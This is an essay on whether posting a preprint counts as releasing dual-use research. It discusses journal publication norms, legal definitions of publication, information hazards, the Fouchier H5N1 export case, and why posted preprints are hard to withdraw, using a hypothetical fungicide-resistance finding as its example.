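# Whether posting a preprint counts as releasing dual-use research

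## Preprints, publication and dual-use research

A preprint is a complete manuscript that its authors make public before peer review, in which a journal's editors ask outside experts to check it. Physicists have posted preprints on arXiv since 1991, biologists on bioRxiv since 2013, and medical researchers on medRxiv since 2019. *Preprint servers and journals* (Chtena, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 preprint servers now exist and cites an estimate that yearly uploads grew from about 3,000 in 1991 to 227,000 in 2019.

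Almost all of this work is harmless, and other scientists benefit from seeing it early. A few papers contain findings that someone could use to cause harm. Safeguards for those papers often apply at publication, when a journal's editors can ask for changes or consult a specialist. Journals mostly don't count a preprint as a publication, but anyone can read one, so posting first can make the findings public before those safeguards apply.

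### One manuscript and its readers

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory that studies wheat diseases finds that a small genetic change lets a common fungus survive the fungicide most farmers rely on. Plant breeders and fungicide makers would want to know this, but so would anyone who wanted a harvest to fail.

The first outsiders to read about the project see only a plan, in the lead scientist's funding proposal. The university's grants office, the funder's staff and a few expert reviewers read it, normally in confidence. Proposals for biological work that looks dangerous have more readers. Under the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, a university committee of at least five people and then a national review body examine certain proposals before a federal agency decides whether to fund them. Even then, the funder could name everyone who has read the proposal.

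Months later the result arrives, and a student presents it at the weekly laboratory meeting. Perhaps fifteen people hear it, including a visitor from another department, and the group leader could name them all from memory.

An open conference talk releases part of a finding. To *release* information is to make it available without being able to control who receives it or how they use it. For example, a few hundred people might attend a talk, some might photograph the slides, and one might describe the finding online that evening. They would have the claim and an outline of the evidence, probably too little to repeat the work, but the speaker would no longer know who has the information or what they will do with it.

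Once the manuscript is complete, the authors choose a preprint server, a public online archive of preprints. MIT advises its researchers to get every co-author's agreement first, and to check whether a sponsor or a confidentiality agreement requires further approval. The authors then upload the file, which at first only the server's screeners can see. bioRxiv (2022) describes two rounds of screening. Staff check that the submission is complete and is a research paper, and then a volunteer scientist considers whether it is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. Screening typically takes 24 to 48 hours and is much less thorough than peer review.

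A preprint is *posted* when the server makes the manuscript readable by anyone, including rival laboratories, reporters and foreign governments. Authors cannot choose partial access. The Open Science Framework, another host, explains in its *Preprint FAQs* that preprints are public unless they are still in moderation. Readers may also be free to pass the paper on. Puebla, Polka and Rieger note in their book on preprints that authors keep the copyright and can choose a licence that lets others reuse the work.

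Submitting a paper to a journal after posting it as a preprint adds hardly any readers. An editor and a few referees receive, in confidence, a manuscript that anyone can already download, and they may spend months reviewing it. medRxiv takes manuscripts until a journal accepts them, so some authors post well before they submit and others during peer review.

The journal accepts and issues the paper once the authors have dealt with the referees' objections. *Publication* here means this step, at a journal or conference, unless a law or rule defines the term differently. It attracts readers who missed the preprint or who wait for referees to approve a result, but it gives no one new access. If the journal requires a subscription, fewer people can open the article than can open the preprint.

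Last, the team deposits its gene sequences, measurements and computer code in a repository, though it could have done so earlier. Anyone can download these files unless the repository limits access, which some can do (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science*). For the wheat fungus, this deposit may matter more than the article, because a reader of the article might learn only that a resistant form exists, while the sequence data would show exactly how it differs.

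*Preprinting Microbiology* (Schloss, 2017) describes the traditional route as group meeting, departmental seminar, conference and publication, and notes the assumption that more experts have vetted the science at each stage. The audience also grew at each stage. A preprint reaches the widest possible audience after a check of a day or two, and the close reading comes later or sometimes not at all. Schloss mentions authors who state outright that they will not send their preprint to a journal.

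### What a preprint does and what it leaves undone

Scholars of publishing divide a journal's work into four functions. Chtena and colleagues trace this list to papers by Kircz, Roosendaal and Geurts in 1996 and 1997.

| Function | What it achieves | Does a preprint perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Fixes who found something first, which earns them credit known as priority | Yes, through a dated, citable record |
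| Certification | Judges through peer review whether the claim holds up | No |
| Awareness | Lets other people learn of the finding | Yes, within days and free of charge |
| Archiving | Keeps the work available so that others can cite it | Yes, usually even after the authors disown it |

Chtena and colleagues add two more functions, recognition (the standing a paper gives its authors) and curation (selecting what deserves attention). They conclude that preprint servers have traditionally done everything except certify and curate. That has changed a little. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that proposed treatments based on computational work alone, which is at least a step towards judging the science.

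Priority is the least certain "yes" in the table. Schloss found that a growing number of societies and journals accepted a preprint as a legitimate claim to have been first, but in 2017 it was too early to know whether the journals would honor such a claim in a dispute. Archiving is much more certain. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), preprints are a permanent part of the scientific record, and servers remove them only in extraordinary circumstances. Authors can ordinarily withdraw a preprint, but this only marks it as work they no longer support. medRxiv adds a watermark and a statement of the reason to a withdrawn paper, and the original stays readable.

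medRxiv also describes its preprints as "complete but unpublished manuscripts". A document that is unpublished and yet permanently on the record sounds like a contradiction. It stops being one if "published" is shorthand for "certified", and that is roughly how the servers use the word.

In a dispute about tardigrades, the microscopic animals also known as water bears, anyone could read, cite and act on a correction for almost four months before a journal certified it. In November 2015 a journal published a study in which researchers reported that about a sixth of a tardigrade's genes came from other organisms. Eight days later, on 1 December, a rival group posted a preprint tracing the result to contaminated samples. As Schloss recounts, the same journal published the rival group's analysis, now peer reviewed, on 24 March 2016.

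The gap was a benefit in that case, but it is a problem when a finding is risky. Harm depends on the finding reaching readers, and a preprint reaches them without certification, the stage at which any journal check for danger takes place. Smith and Sandbrink report that some journals ask referees to help spot risks of misuse, and that in 2014 some information was removed from two manuscripts on a new botulinum toxin after editors, authors and US officials discussed them. They also concede that journals never controlled personal websites, news articles or conference talks.

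A finding can be dangerous even if it hasn't been peer reviewed. If the wheat team is right about the fungus, its finding was correct before any referee read it, and a reader with the relevant training may well be able to tell.

### Dual-use research of concern and information hazards

*Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose results people could put to good or harmful use, which includes a great deal of science. *Dual-use research of concern* (DURC) is a much narrower category, limited to legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. The United States Government (2024) formally defines DURC as life-sciences research that can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply in this way with little or no modification. The misuse must pose a significant threat to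 public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security, among other things. "Reasonably anticipated" means that relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of this outcome, so the definition excludes harms that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The wheat study is a candidate for the DURC label because its main result is what a saboteur would want. A study of how much sunlight the same wheat needs might conceivably help a saboteur too, but nobody would call it DURC. The US policy of July 2026, which replaced the 2024 policy, centers on a different term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", but scientists and preprint servers still speak of DURC.

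An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this definition in *Information Hazards* (2011). It covers information that has spread or might spread, whether the information causes harm directly or helps somebody who intends harm. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary facts about where a family keeps its money and when it will be home become dangerous when a burglar knows them.

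Bostrom also classifies hazards by what is disclosed. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a well-prepared person who will work out the details; sometimes just knowing that something is possible is valuable. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public, which saves an adversary the search. The wheat team's conference talk revealed mostly the idea, and its deposit revealed the data. A newspaper story about how worrying the preprint is would add an attention hazard.

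Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a class of research, while an information hazard is a kind of risk, which can come from research or from other information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, defines an "information hazard of concern" in nearly the words of the US definition of DURC, but covers only information and leaves out technologies, products and equipment. This narrower scope suits the subject of posting because a laboratory doing DURC may hold dangerous samples as well as dangerous knowledge, and a preprint can release only the knowledge.

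### The question

Suppose the wheat team's university requires a risk review before publication. The team posts its preprint on Monday and submits the paper to a journal on Tuesday. The review committee meets a month later, well before the journal decides whether to publish. Has the team followed the rule, evaded it, or made it pointless?

The university required a review before publication. If "publication" is meant as journals use the word, that rule was met, because the review came before the journal article.

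Whether the charge of evasion is fair depends on what the university wanted. If it wanted someone other than the authors to assess the danger before the details became public, the team kept to the wording but defeated the purpose, intentionally or not. The authors might reply that the server's screeners had already considered public harm, but the strength of that defence depends on how good the screening was.

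The rule looks pointless to the committee once a preprint is public. Members can still ask for a paragraph to be cut from the journal version, but anyone can read it in the preprint. The cut would also create an attention hazard, because a reader who compares the two versions will see which passage worried the experts.

All three answers could be true of the same team at the same time. Whether a review can wait until after posting depends largely on its purpose. A review for accuracy is nearly as useful afterward, because authors can correct errors in a later version. A review for danger loses most of its value by then, since people who read the first version still have the information even if a later one removes it.

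Existing rules do not settle whether posting a preprint counts as releasing dual-use research. The United States Government's 2026 policy suggests that "publication outlets" consider review procedures for potentially dangerous work and that journal editors give such manuscripts extra scrutiny. It does not mention preprints. The safeguards it lists for researchers to include in their plans include "other information sharing management", which may or may not cover preprint servers.

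People who have thought about the problem tend towards one of four positions. The first is that posting is not publication, so a rule about publication does not yet apply. The second is that posting is release, because strangers can read and copy the work from that moment and nobody can reliably recall it. The third is that the decision should be made before there is a paper, when the research is designed and funded, because few people know about it then and the risky result does not yet exist. The fourth is that open posting should be the default, because early sharing does a great deal of good and dangerous papers are rare, and that anyone who wants to hold a paper back should have to justify it.

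## The case that posting a preprint is not publication

Hiring committees usually count a paper as published only once a journal has issued it. If the wheat team's university used the word "published" without redefining it, the team can fairly reply that it had published nothing on the Monday it posted the preprint. On this view, a preprint is a draft with more readers than usual, and a rule about publication applies only if a journal later issues it.

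Most journal editors now accept this, but some of the most powerful ones used to insist on the opposite.

### How journals came to accept posted work

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere. Samuel Goudsmit had set a similar policy at *Physical Review Letters* in 1960, but the policy became known as the *Ingelfinger rule*. *Science* and many biomedical journals adopted it. In 1995 the *New England Journal*'s editors Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell extended the rule to the web, writing that a manuscript on a computer open to anyone on the internet would count as already published. For medical researchers in the late 1990s, posting a manuscript therefore counted as publication and could keep it out of the best-known journals.

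By then, physicists had made such a rule unworkable in their own field. By 2000, arXiv held more than 120,000 papers. In *E-Knowledge*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2000) recounts that physics journals had to adapt because authors "simply went ahead and did it". The American Physical Society formally acknowledged its authors' right to post.

Harnad wanted every other discipline to follow. *Ingelfinger Over-Ruled* (2000) examines the four justifications that editors gave for the rule, three of which concerned the journals' own business. Editors did not want unpaid referees to spend time on work that was already public, but Harnad thought this reasonable only if another journal had already refereed the paper. They feared losing prestige if the contents had appeared elsewhere, and Harnad answered that the author carried that risk, since the journal would print only what passed review.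 They also feared that nobody would subscribe to read what was free online. Harnad took this to be the real reason, and thought it put subscription income ahead of the interests of research. He did not dismiss the fourth justification, public health.

Harnad also supplied terms that many defenders of preprints still use. *For Whom the Gate Tolls?* (2001) distinguishes *self-publishing*, as through a vanity press, from *self-archiving*, in which researchers put free copies of their papers in a public archive and leave the refereeing to journals. The distinction works best for articles that a journal has already published. It is harder to apply to unrefereed preprints, and Harnad's critics challenged him on this in the online forum he moderated.

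In February 2000 Bernard Naylor argued that an article is published the first time somebody offers it to the whole world, whether or not a referee has seen it. Harnad (2000) replied that academics who ask about posting want to know whether the paper will count on a CV, not whether it is legally published, and that an unrefereed paper will not count. Two years later Laurence Bebbington, a law librarian, made the same point as Naylor by quoting the British copyright statute. Harnad (2002) answered that a preprint is "p-published but not q-published", where *p* stands for the legal sense and *q* for quality, meaning that a journal has refereed and accepted the work.

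The librarian Rick Anderson, whose objections Harnad (2004) quoted and answered, called the line between archiving and publishing "a distinction without a difference", because the public gets the article either way. The two men disagreed less than it seemed, since Harnad had already granted that posting publishes a paper in the legal sense. He denied that posting gives it the standing of a refereed article, and Anderson's point about access does not refute this.

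Editors gave up the rule slowly. Harnad (2000) named *Science*, the *New England Journal* and the journals of the American Psychological Association among those still applying it, though he added that most journals did not. In 2004 R. Stephen Berry reported on Harnad's forum that the American Chemical Society refused papers already posted on open sites such as arXiv. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, argued in a 2000 talk, *Is Acknowledged Self-Archiving Prior Publication?*, that the ethical question was whether the author had disclosed the earlier version. He did not think the ideas had to be entirely new to readers.

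Current policies largely follow that reasoning. In a statement drafted for a meeting of ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints in biology, the Royal Society, PLOS, eLife and EMBO Press declared that posting on a recognised server "does not constitute prior publication". They also promised that posting would not breach their press embargoes or count against a paper in review. According to the author guide Journal Metrics (2026), the *New England Journal*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ* now take papers already posted as preprints, and many journals ask authors to disclose the preprint when they submit.

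The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, is more guarded. According to the EQUATOR Network's *ICMJE Recommendations updated to include new section on preprints*, the committee used to mention preprints only in connection with duplicate publication. It now gives them their own section within *Overlapping Publications*, where it warns authors that posting a preprint may affect a journal's interest in a paper and leaves each journal to set and explain its own policy. The committee still allows that prior publication can include releasing information into the public domain. The ICMJE (2026) did not list preprints among the changes in its January revision.

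### What the distinction protects

The exemption for preprints most obviously benefits researchers who want to share results early. Without it, the Ingelfinger rule made a young biologist choose between showing colleagues a finding now and keeping a chance at the journal article that might lead to a job. A preprint also helps establish priority. eLife's *What we have learned about preprints* describes posting as a better defence against being scooped than waiting out a journal's unpredictable delays. eLife adds that most journals that encourage preprints will not mark a paper down because a rival published while it was under review.

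Calling preprints "unpublished" also helps readers. A doctor who sees the word on a medRxiv paper knows that no journal has vouched for the treatment it describes. If posting counted as full publication, anyone who could get a file through a two-day screening could claim the standing of a refereed author, and the doctor could no longer tell from the label whether a paper had been reviewed. The ICMJE's guidance supports this distinction by asking authors to choose archives that clearly mark preprints as unreviewed, and asking anyone who cites a preprint to identify it as one.

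Another argument is that researchers need fair notice of which acts a rule covers. Group meetings, seminars and conference talks have never counted as publication in the ordinary academic sense. If a university punished the wheat team for "publishing" on Monday, it would be applying, after the event, a meaning that hardly any scientist uses. The university could have named posting in its rule if it wanted to control it.

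I think these are good reasons to keep the word as journals use it, but they concern a paper's status, and the text may hardly change when the status does. *Funders Roll Out Next Gen Open Policies*, from the open-access group SPARC, cites several studies that found preprints often change little on the way to a journal. Harnad relied on this when he advised authors whose publisher forbade them to post the refereed version to leave the original preprint online and add a list of corrections beside it. A reader could then reconstruct more or less the whole article from two files that were unpublished in Harnad's quality sense.

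### A funder that requires preprints

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, used to encourage preprints and now requires them. Its *Immediate Access to Research* policy applies to papers submitted on or after 1 January 2026. HHMI scientists must post a preprint of each original research article to which their laboratory made a major contribution, under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it with credit. The preprint must appear on or before the day the article is submitted to a journal. Authors must also post a revised version if peer review or new results lead to substantial changes.

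Michele Avissar-Whiting, HHMI's director of open science strategy, told SPARC that about half of HHMI's articles were already appearing first as preprints without any mandate, compared with 13% in the life sciences generally. The mandate strongly supports the norm in one respect, because a journal that still refused posted work would be turning away every major paper from HHMI's laboratories.

HHMI's policy partly undermines the norm that a preprint is not a publication. When HHMI reviews its scientists, it treats the latest preprint as the official version of a paper and disregards any later journal article. Harnad's test of a publication in the quality sense was whether the people who assess researchers count it, and HHMI's assessors now count preprints. HHMI also describes preprints on its website as manuscripts "published by authors". Its preprints are still unrefereed, so the warning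 to readers holds, but it is no longer true everywhere that preprints don't count for a researcher's career.

The mandate also requires an HHMI scientist's paper to be public on or before the day a journal first receives it, so an editor who spots a danger will nearly always be too late to keep the paper from readers. The policy exempts reviews, commentaries and similar articles, but not findings that someone could misuse. Another funder, the Astera Institute, forbids its researchers to spend its money or their funded time on journal publication. A university rule requiring review "before publication" might therefore never apply to their work.

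### What each definition of publication is for

*The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) dates publication from the day the final, edited article first becomes available. The policy uses this date only to determine when the accepted manuscript of a paper funded by the US agency must become free to read. A preprint posted a year earlier would not change the date.

The same posted manuscript can be published for one purpose and unpublished for another.

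| Whose definition | What it settles | Does a posted preprint count as published? |
|---|---|---|
| Most journals | Whether they will still consider the paper | No |
| NIH | When the accepted manuscript must be free | No |
| Zoological naming code | Which name an animal bears, and from what date | No, if it is a preliminary version |
| US copyright law | Which remedies and formalities apply | Unsettled |
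| UK copyright law | Which copyright rules apply | Yes |
| Patent law | Whether an invention is still new | Yes |
| US export rules | Whether the state still controls the technology | Yes, if access is unrestricted |

Biologists' naming codes are stricter than journals about what counts as publication. The International Code of Zoological Nomenclature determines whose name stands when two people name the same beetle. This requires a single fixed text with a single date, so the code excludes preliminary versions that appear online before the publication itself. Authors can also disclaim publication by stating that a work is not meant for naming purposes. Bacteriologists recognise a new name only once it has appeared in one designated journal, either in an article or in that journal's lists of names proposed elsewhere. Every specialist may have read the preprint by then, but this is not a concern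 because a name does no harm before it is official.

Copyright law uses publication to help determine an author's legal rights, but countries differ on whether posting a work online counts. The British statute that Bebbington quoted includes making a written work available to the public through an electronic retrieval system, a description that fits a preprint server fairly well. Under the American statute, publication involves distributing copies to the public, and a public display is not enough by itself. Federal judges in New York have split over whether posting something online is more like distribution or display. In *Getaped.com v. Cangemi* (2002), the court held that posting a web page published it, since any visitor could make a copy, but in *Einhorn v. Mergatroyd Productions* (2006), another judge held that posting alone was not publication. This disagreement matters in a suit over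 a copied paper but has no bearing on whether a stranger has read it.

Patent law comes much closer to the question of misuse. A patent rewards an inventor for giving the public something new, so examiners need to know what the public already had. In Europe, anything made available to the public before the application counts against it. American law has a similar test but gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure. In 2004 a US appeals court ruled in *In re Klopfenstein* that a poster displayed for about three days in all could defeat a patent application, even though the presenters had handed out no copies. A preprint would meet that standard easily. Katherine Porter had already written to Harnad's forum in February 2000 that patent examiners would have to know the preprint literature.

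Patent examiners deciding whether an earlier document defeats an invention's novelty ask whether outsiders could get the document and whether it contains enough detail for a skilled reader to make the invention. Someone assessing the danger of the wheat preprint would ask much the same questions, and neither answer depends on peer review.

Export law also defines publication by access. The United States restricts who may receive certain sensitive technology, including some know-how about dangerous organisms. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.7), unclassified technology is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and the section lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. Published technology is no longer subject to the regulations, with a few exceptions such as certain encryption software and computer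 files for making guns. Sending a manuscript to a journal's editors and referees also counts as publication if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

People who believe that posting is release can cite this rule to support the factual claim that an open website makes information available to everyone. But the rule marks the point where the government stops trying to control a technology, and it involves no judgment about whether posting was wise.

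Withholding a paper can trigger those controls. In May 2024, the United States Government advised funders to consider requesting voluntary redactions if other measures could not contain a project's risks. It warned in a footnote that restricting publication could have implications under export law. The policy that this guidance accompanied was replaced in 2026, but the export rules do not depend on it. Under a related export rule, the results of fundamental research are exempt while the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. If the wheat fungus were on the control list and the team agreed to keep its sequence data secret, the data might lose the exemption, and the group leader could then need a licence to show them to a foreign student in the same lab. A team that posted everything would not have this problem, so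 the rule could discourage careful researchers from withholding data.

### The Dutch export licence

The Netherlands took a stricter view of export law. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012, during an international dispute over whether to publish the work, the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington.

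European export rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier objected that governments should not license scientific papers. He applied under protest and received the licence in April, and *Science* published the article in June. Erasmus still went to court to establish that he had never needed permission. It lost in September 2013, when a district court read both exemptions narrowly. In July 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence, reasoning that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the question because it had obtained one.

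The Dutch government intervened when Fouchier was about to send a confidential file to an editor and some referees, the step that normally adds the fewest readers. Under the American rule, that submission would itself have counted as publication and so been free of control. Dutch officials regarded it as an export because controlled information was about to leave the European Union.

Posting a preprint would probably also have counted as an export. The European rules in force at the time covered making technology available electronically to people outside the Union, which a public server does. The definition of an export did not depend on publication, so it probably would not have helped Fouchier to argue that a preprint is not a publication, though he would have been right by the standards of most journals. No court has tested this.

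### Whether anyone offered the norm as an answer about harm

In the argument over the Ingelfinger rule, the appeal to harm came from editors who treated posting as publication. They said they were protecting public health, because patients might suffer if unrefereed medical claims reached them. This was the justification that Harnad did not dismiss. In *Ingelfinger Over-Ruled* he agreed that it still held for the small share of biomedical findings that might endanger health, but he thought journals could no longer do anything about it. They could not police the web, he wrote, so the job "must be left to researchers' institutions and governments".

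Harnad, an energetic champion of posting preprints, accepted that somebody might need to check certain papers before they were posted. In *E-Knowledge*, he defended a proposed American archive for biomedical papers and mentioned plans for others to vet unrefereed clinical preprints to protect public health. He did not argue that a preprint is harmless because it is unpublished.

Everyone in that debate worried mostly about harm from error. A false claim about a drug could hurt people who believed it. Peer review is a sensible, if imperfect, defence against such errors, but not against the misuse of a true finding such as the wheat team's. Harnad made a similar point about credit in the forum in 2000, writing that if he were the first to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it would hardly matter whether a journal ever printed the proof.

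The ICMJE's advice on choosing a preprint archive shows where editors' attention has been. It recommends six features:

- a clear label for unreviewed work
- disclosure of authors' interests
- disclosure of funding
- a way for readers to raise concerns
- proper notices when authors withdraw a paper
- a link to any later journal article

A reader could use the fourth to report a dangerous paper, but only after it was public. The others help readers judge how far to trust a paper. None is meant to keep a reliable finding from someone who would misuse it.

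The norm therefore gives the wheat team a decent defence against the charge of breaking a badly worded rule, and good reason to expect that a journal will still consider its paper. It does not support the claim that the finding was still contained on Monday night. The 2024 US guidance, written with misuse in mind, mostly avoided the problem by referring to "communicating" research. Under it, reviewers were to consider what had already become public through meetings, press releases or the internet. A university that wants a paper assessed before strangers can read it could likewise require the review before authors make their findings public in any form.

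## The case that posting is release because it cannot be undone

Once the wheat team's preprint goes up on Monday, the team can no longer say who has the finding. People who regard posting as release think this matters far more than whether anyone calls the manuscript published. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who wants to misuse a finding needs access to it, and does not need a journal's approval of it.
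2. Posting gives everyone access.
3. Nobody can take that access back.
4. A safety review must therefore come before posting.

Smith and Sandbrink make a similar argument when they warn that preprints undermine safeguards that rely on journals to review risky work at publication. They go further than the fourth step by calling for oversight to begin when a project is designed and funded.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that posting cannot be undone. If a server could delete every copy of a paper and erase readers' memory of it, a review after posting would be nearly as good as one before.

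### Access without certification

The first premise is mostly right. Peer review has some value to a saboteur, who could waste months acting on a faulty preprint, but a trained reader could just try the experiment.

Access alone isn't enough for misuse, which also takes skill, equipment and materials. Smith and Sandbrink point out that detailed protocols can reduce the hands-on knowledge a procedure requires, so how much a preprint helps depends on what it includes. People disagree about how much published information helps in practice, and defenders of open posting emphasize this dispute. The premise here is only that the lack of journal certification would not stop anyone from misusing a preprint.

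The second premise is almost literally true, and patent and export law treat an open website as public. Preprint servers also send papers to people who never visit the site. medRxiv sorts its preprints into about 50 subject categories and uses them for article feeds and social media posts. A crop scientist who follows the right feed might see the wheat paper the same day without looking for it.

### What a server can take back

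Authors can delete a submission outright only in the short time before the server makes it public, according to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article* and *Instructions for Authors* from the multidisciplinary server Preprints.org. After that, the servers' rules differ.

| Server | What withdrawal does | When the whole paper can come down | What others may do with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Adds a notice with no file attached; earlier versions keep their full text | Authors cannot require it, though arXiv can remove papers itself | Depends on the authors' licence; most papers carry one that does not let others redistribute them |
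| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Makes a notice the default page; the original stays readable with a watermark | Very rarely, for legal reasons or because of danger | Depends on the authors' licence, from no reuse without permission to unrestricted use |
| Preprints.org | Authors cannot withdraw a posted paper | Editors may remove it for misconduct, serious error or illegality | Copy, share and adapt it, with credit |

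arXiv is strict about permanence. Its page on *Submission Version Availability* treats each public version as a lasting part of the scientific record that may not be removed. It also asks authors for a specific reason when they withdraw a paper, and shows that reason to readers. If the wheat team wrote "withdrawn because a saboteur could use it", the notice would sit one click away from the version a saboteur could use. A vaguer reason would draw less attention, but would leave the same file in place.

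Withdrawing a paper from arXiv may remove slightly more than the help page suggests. The page shows an earlier version still available both as a PDF and as the source files from which arXiv produces the PDF. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a check of 25 randomly chosen papers that authors had withdrawn as duplicates, and none still had downloadable source files. This inconveniences software that works from source files, but readers need only the PDF, and the project's own source files survived in copies downloaded before the withdrawals.

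On bioRxiv and medRxiv, withdrawal is meant for flawed work, including fraud that an author's institution reports. Since August 2023, according to bioRxiv, the word "Withdrawn" has also appeared at the start of the paper's title, so that people who find the paper through a search index see the warning. The label helps keep readers from believing a false result, but it would not deter someone who wanted to misuse a sound and dangerous paper.

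Removal is the better remedy for a dangerous paper, and both bioRxiv and medRxiv allow it. bioRxiv's policy covers information that "endangers the public or an individual", and medRxiv reserves the right to remove any preprint for any reason. medRxiv says it otherwise refuses authors' requests for removal because services such as Google Scholar index each preprint, which creates a "permanent digital presence independent of medRxiv records".

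Preprints.org does not list danger to the public among its three grounds for removing a paper, although it keeps a general right to remove papers for "sufficient reason". Its author guide *Withdrawing Your Preprint* calls posting the "point of no return". *A New Look and a New Policy* (2018) announced that the server would wait a week after posting before registering a paper's digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code used to cite it. A number of authors had asked to withdraw papers soon after posting, and the delay gave them time to do so. But anyone could read the paper during that week, so the delay protected authors from embarrassment much better than it could have protected the public from a dangerous finding.

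The Open Science Framework comes closest to letting authors recall a preprint. According to its help page *Withdrawing a Preprint*, withdrawal removes the content and leaves only basic details such as the title and authors, plus a reason if the authors give one. If a service has moderators, they must approve the request. Even then, withdrawal affects only the Framework's own copy.

### Licences that cannot be tightened

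A preprint's licence determines whether others may lawfully keep a copy online. Every paper on Preprints.org carries a licence that lets anyone distribute it with credit, and authors must accept that their work may appear on other websites. HHMI requires its scientists to choose similar terms for their preprints. If one of these papers proved dangerous, a website hosting a copy could lawfully refuse to take it down.

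bioRxiv (2026) now lets authors loosen the licence on a posted preprint, for example to satisfy a funder, but not tighten it. It says that Creative Commons licences, the standard public licences for sharing work, are immutable, and that a stricter licence would be ineffective because PDFs would already be on the internet. So bioRxiv accepts the third premise even in a routine matter of copyright.

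A restrictive licence would give the wheat team grounds to complain to a website that reposted the paper, but it would do nothing about copies people had already downloaded. Copyright also protects the paper's wording but not the fact that a particular genetic change defeats the fungicide, so anyone could still use that fact.

### Copies elsewhere

Servers encourage bulk copying. bioRxiv (2020) announced that anyone could download its full text in bulk, arguing that free access should extend to machine analysis as well as human readers. *An XML Repository of All medRxiv Articles is Now Available* (bioRxiv, 2021) announced the same access to medRxiv's papers. arXiv's help page on *bulk data* directs users to full-text copies of its papers on Amazon's cloud service and on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site.

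Other organisations then keep their own copies. OpenAlex's *Full-text PDFs* describes a store of about 60 million papers and other works, from which a user with a free account can download around 1,000 files a day. PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive, has also collected preprints. *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* reports that library staff ran weekly scripts to add new versions from bioRxiv and medRxiv, and that earlier versions stayed accessible. A separate weekly check identified withdrawn preprints, and their withdrawal notices were added.

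If bioRxiv removed the wheat paper, each of these organisations would have to find out and then decide to act. *Europe PMC in 2023*, an account of a large European index of biomedical papers, reports that there is no central way to collect information about removals from preprint servers. Europe PMC uses a partly automated process that can identify withdrawn or removed preprints only where it holds the full text. When it learns of a removal, it puts a red banner on the record, as *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* explains. This is good practice for a flawed paper, but if the paper is dangerous, the banner singles out a title worth looking for elsewhere.

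Nobody can list every place that holds a copy. A web archive may have saved the page, subscribers may have the abstract in an email alert, and someone may have posted a picture of the main figure. The team could write to the archive, but not to everyone who saved the PDF.

A preprint from early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how little time there is to withdraw a paper before it does harm. On 31 January 2020, researchers posted a paper on bioRxiv that claimed to find "uncanny similarities" between the new coronavirus and HIV. Experts criticised it heavily, and the researchers withdrew it two days later. By then it had set off conspiracy theories, according to *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic*. *The virality of flawed science* cites the case as an example of how a preprint can influence an already heated public conversation. Critics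 could at least rebut this paper because it was wrong, which they could not do with accurate dual-use findings.

Companies and researchers also copy papers to train AI models. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that peS2o, a public collection of academic papers for training language models, contained about 12,229 of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or roughly one in three. In health and biology the share was 48%. The search matched papers by title and year, and 145 of the 150 matches checked were correct. A model trained on a paper cannot necessarily repeat its details, but the developer cannot easily remove the paper from the model after training.

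### What survives, and how soon readers arrive

The best measurements of what stays online after a takedown come from retracted papers. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* followed 46 retracted articles on COVID-19. In December 2020, 27 were still online with no sign of the retraction, 15 in full and 12 as abstracts. These copies were mainly on the preprint servers medRxiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and on ResearchGate, a social network for researchers. Some full copies had stayed up unmarked for more than eight months.

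Scientists also keep citing papers after they are retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* also describes a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier, 53% of which were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026) cites Hsiao and Schneider's finding that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mention the retraction.

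These papers were mostly unreliable, and nobody had tried to suppress them for safety. Organisations holding copies of a dangerous paper might cooperate much faster, but people might also copy it on purpose once they heard that somebody wanted it gone. Researchers already collect withdrawn work for good reasons. For example, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv, with the authors' comments, and sorted the reasons for withdrawal into ten categories.

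Preprint downloads tend to be highest in the first month, so a late removal may come after much of the reading it was meant to prevent. Abdill and Blekhman, in *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints*, collected download figures for all 37,648 papers posted in bioRxiv's first five years. The median preprint had 73 downloads in its first month, 46 in its second and 27 in its third. The median total was 279, although half of the papers had been online for less than a year.

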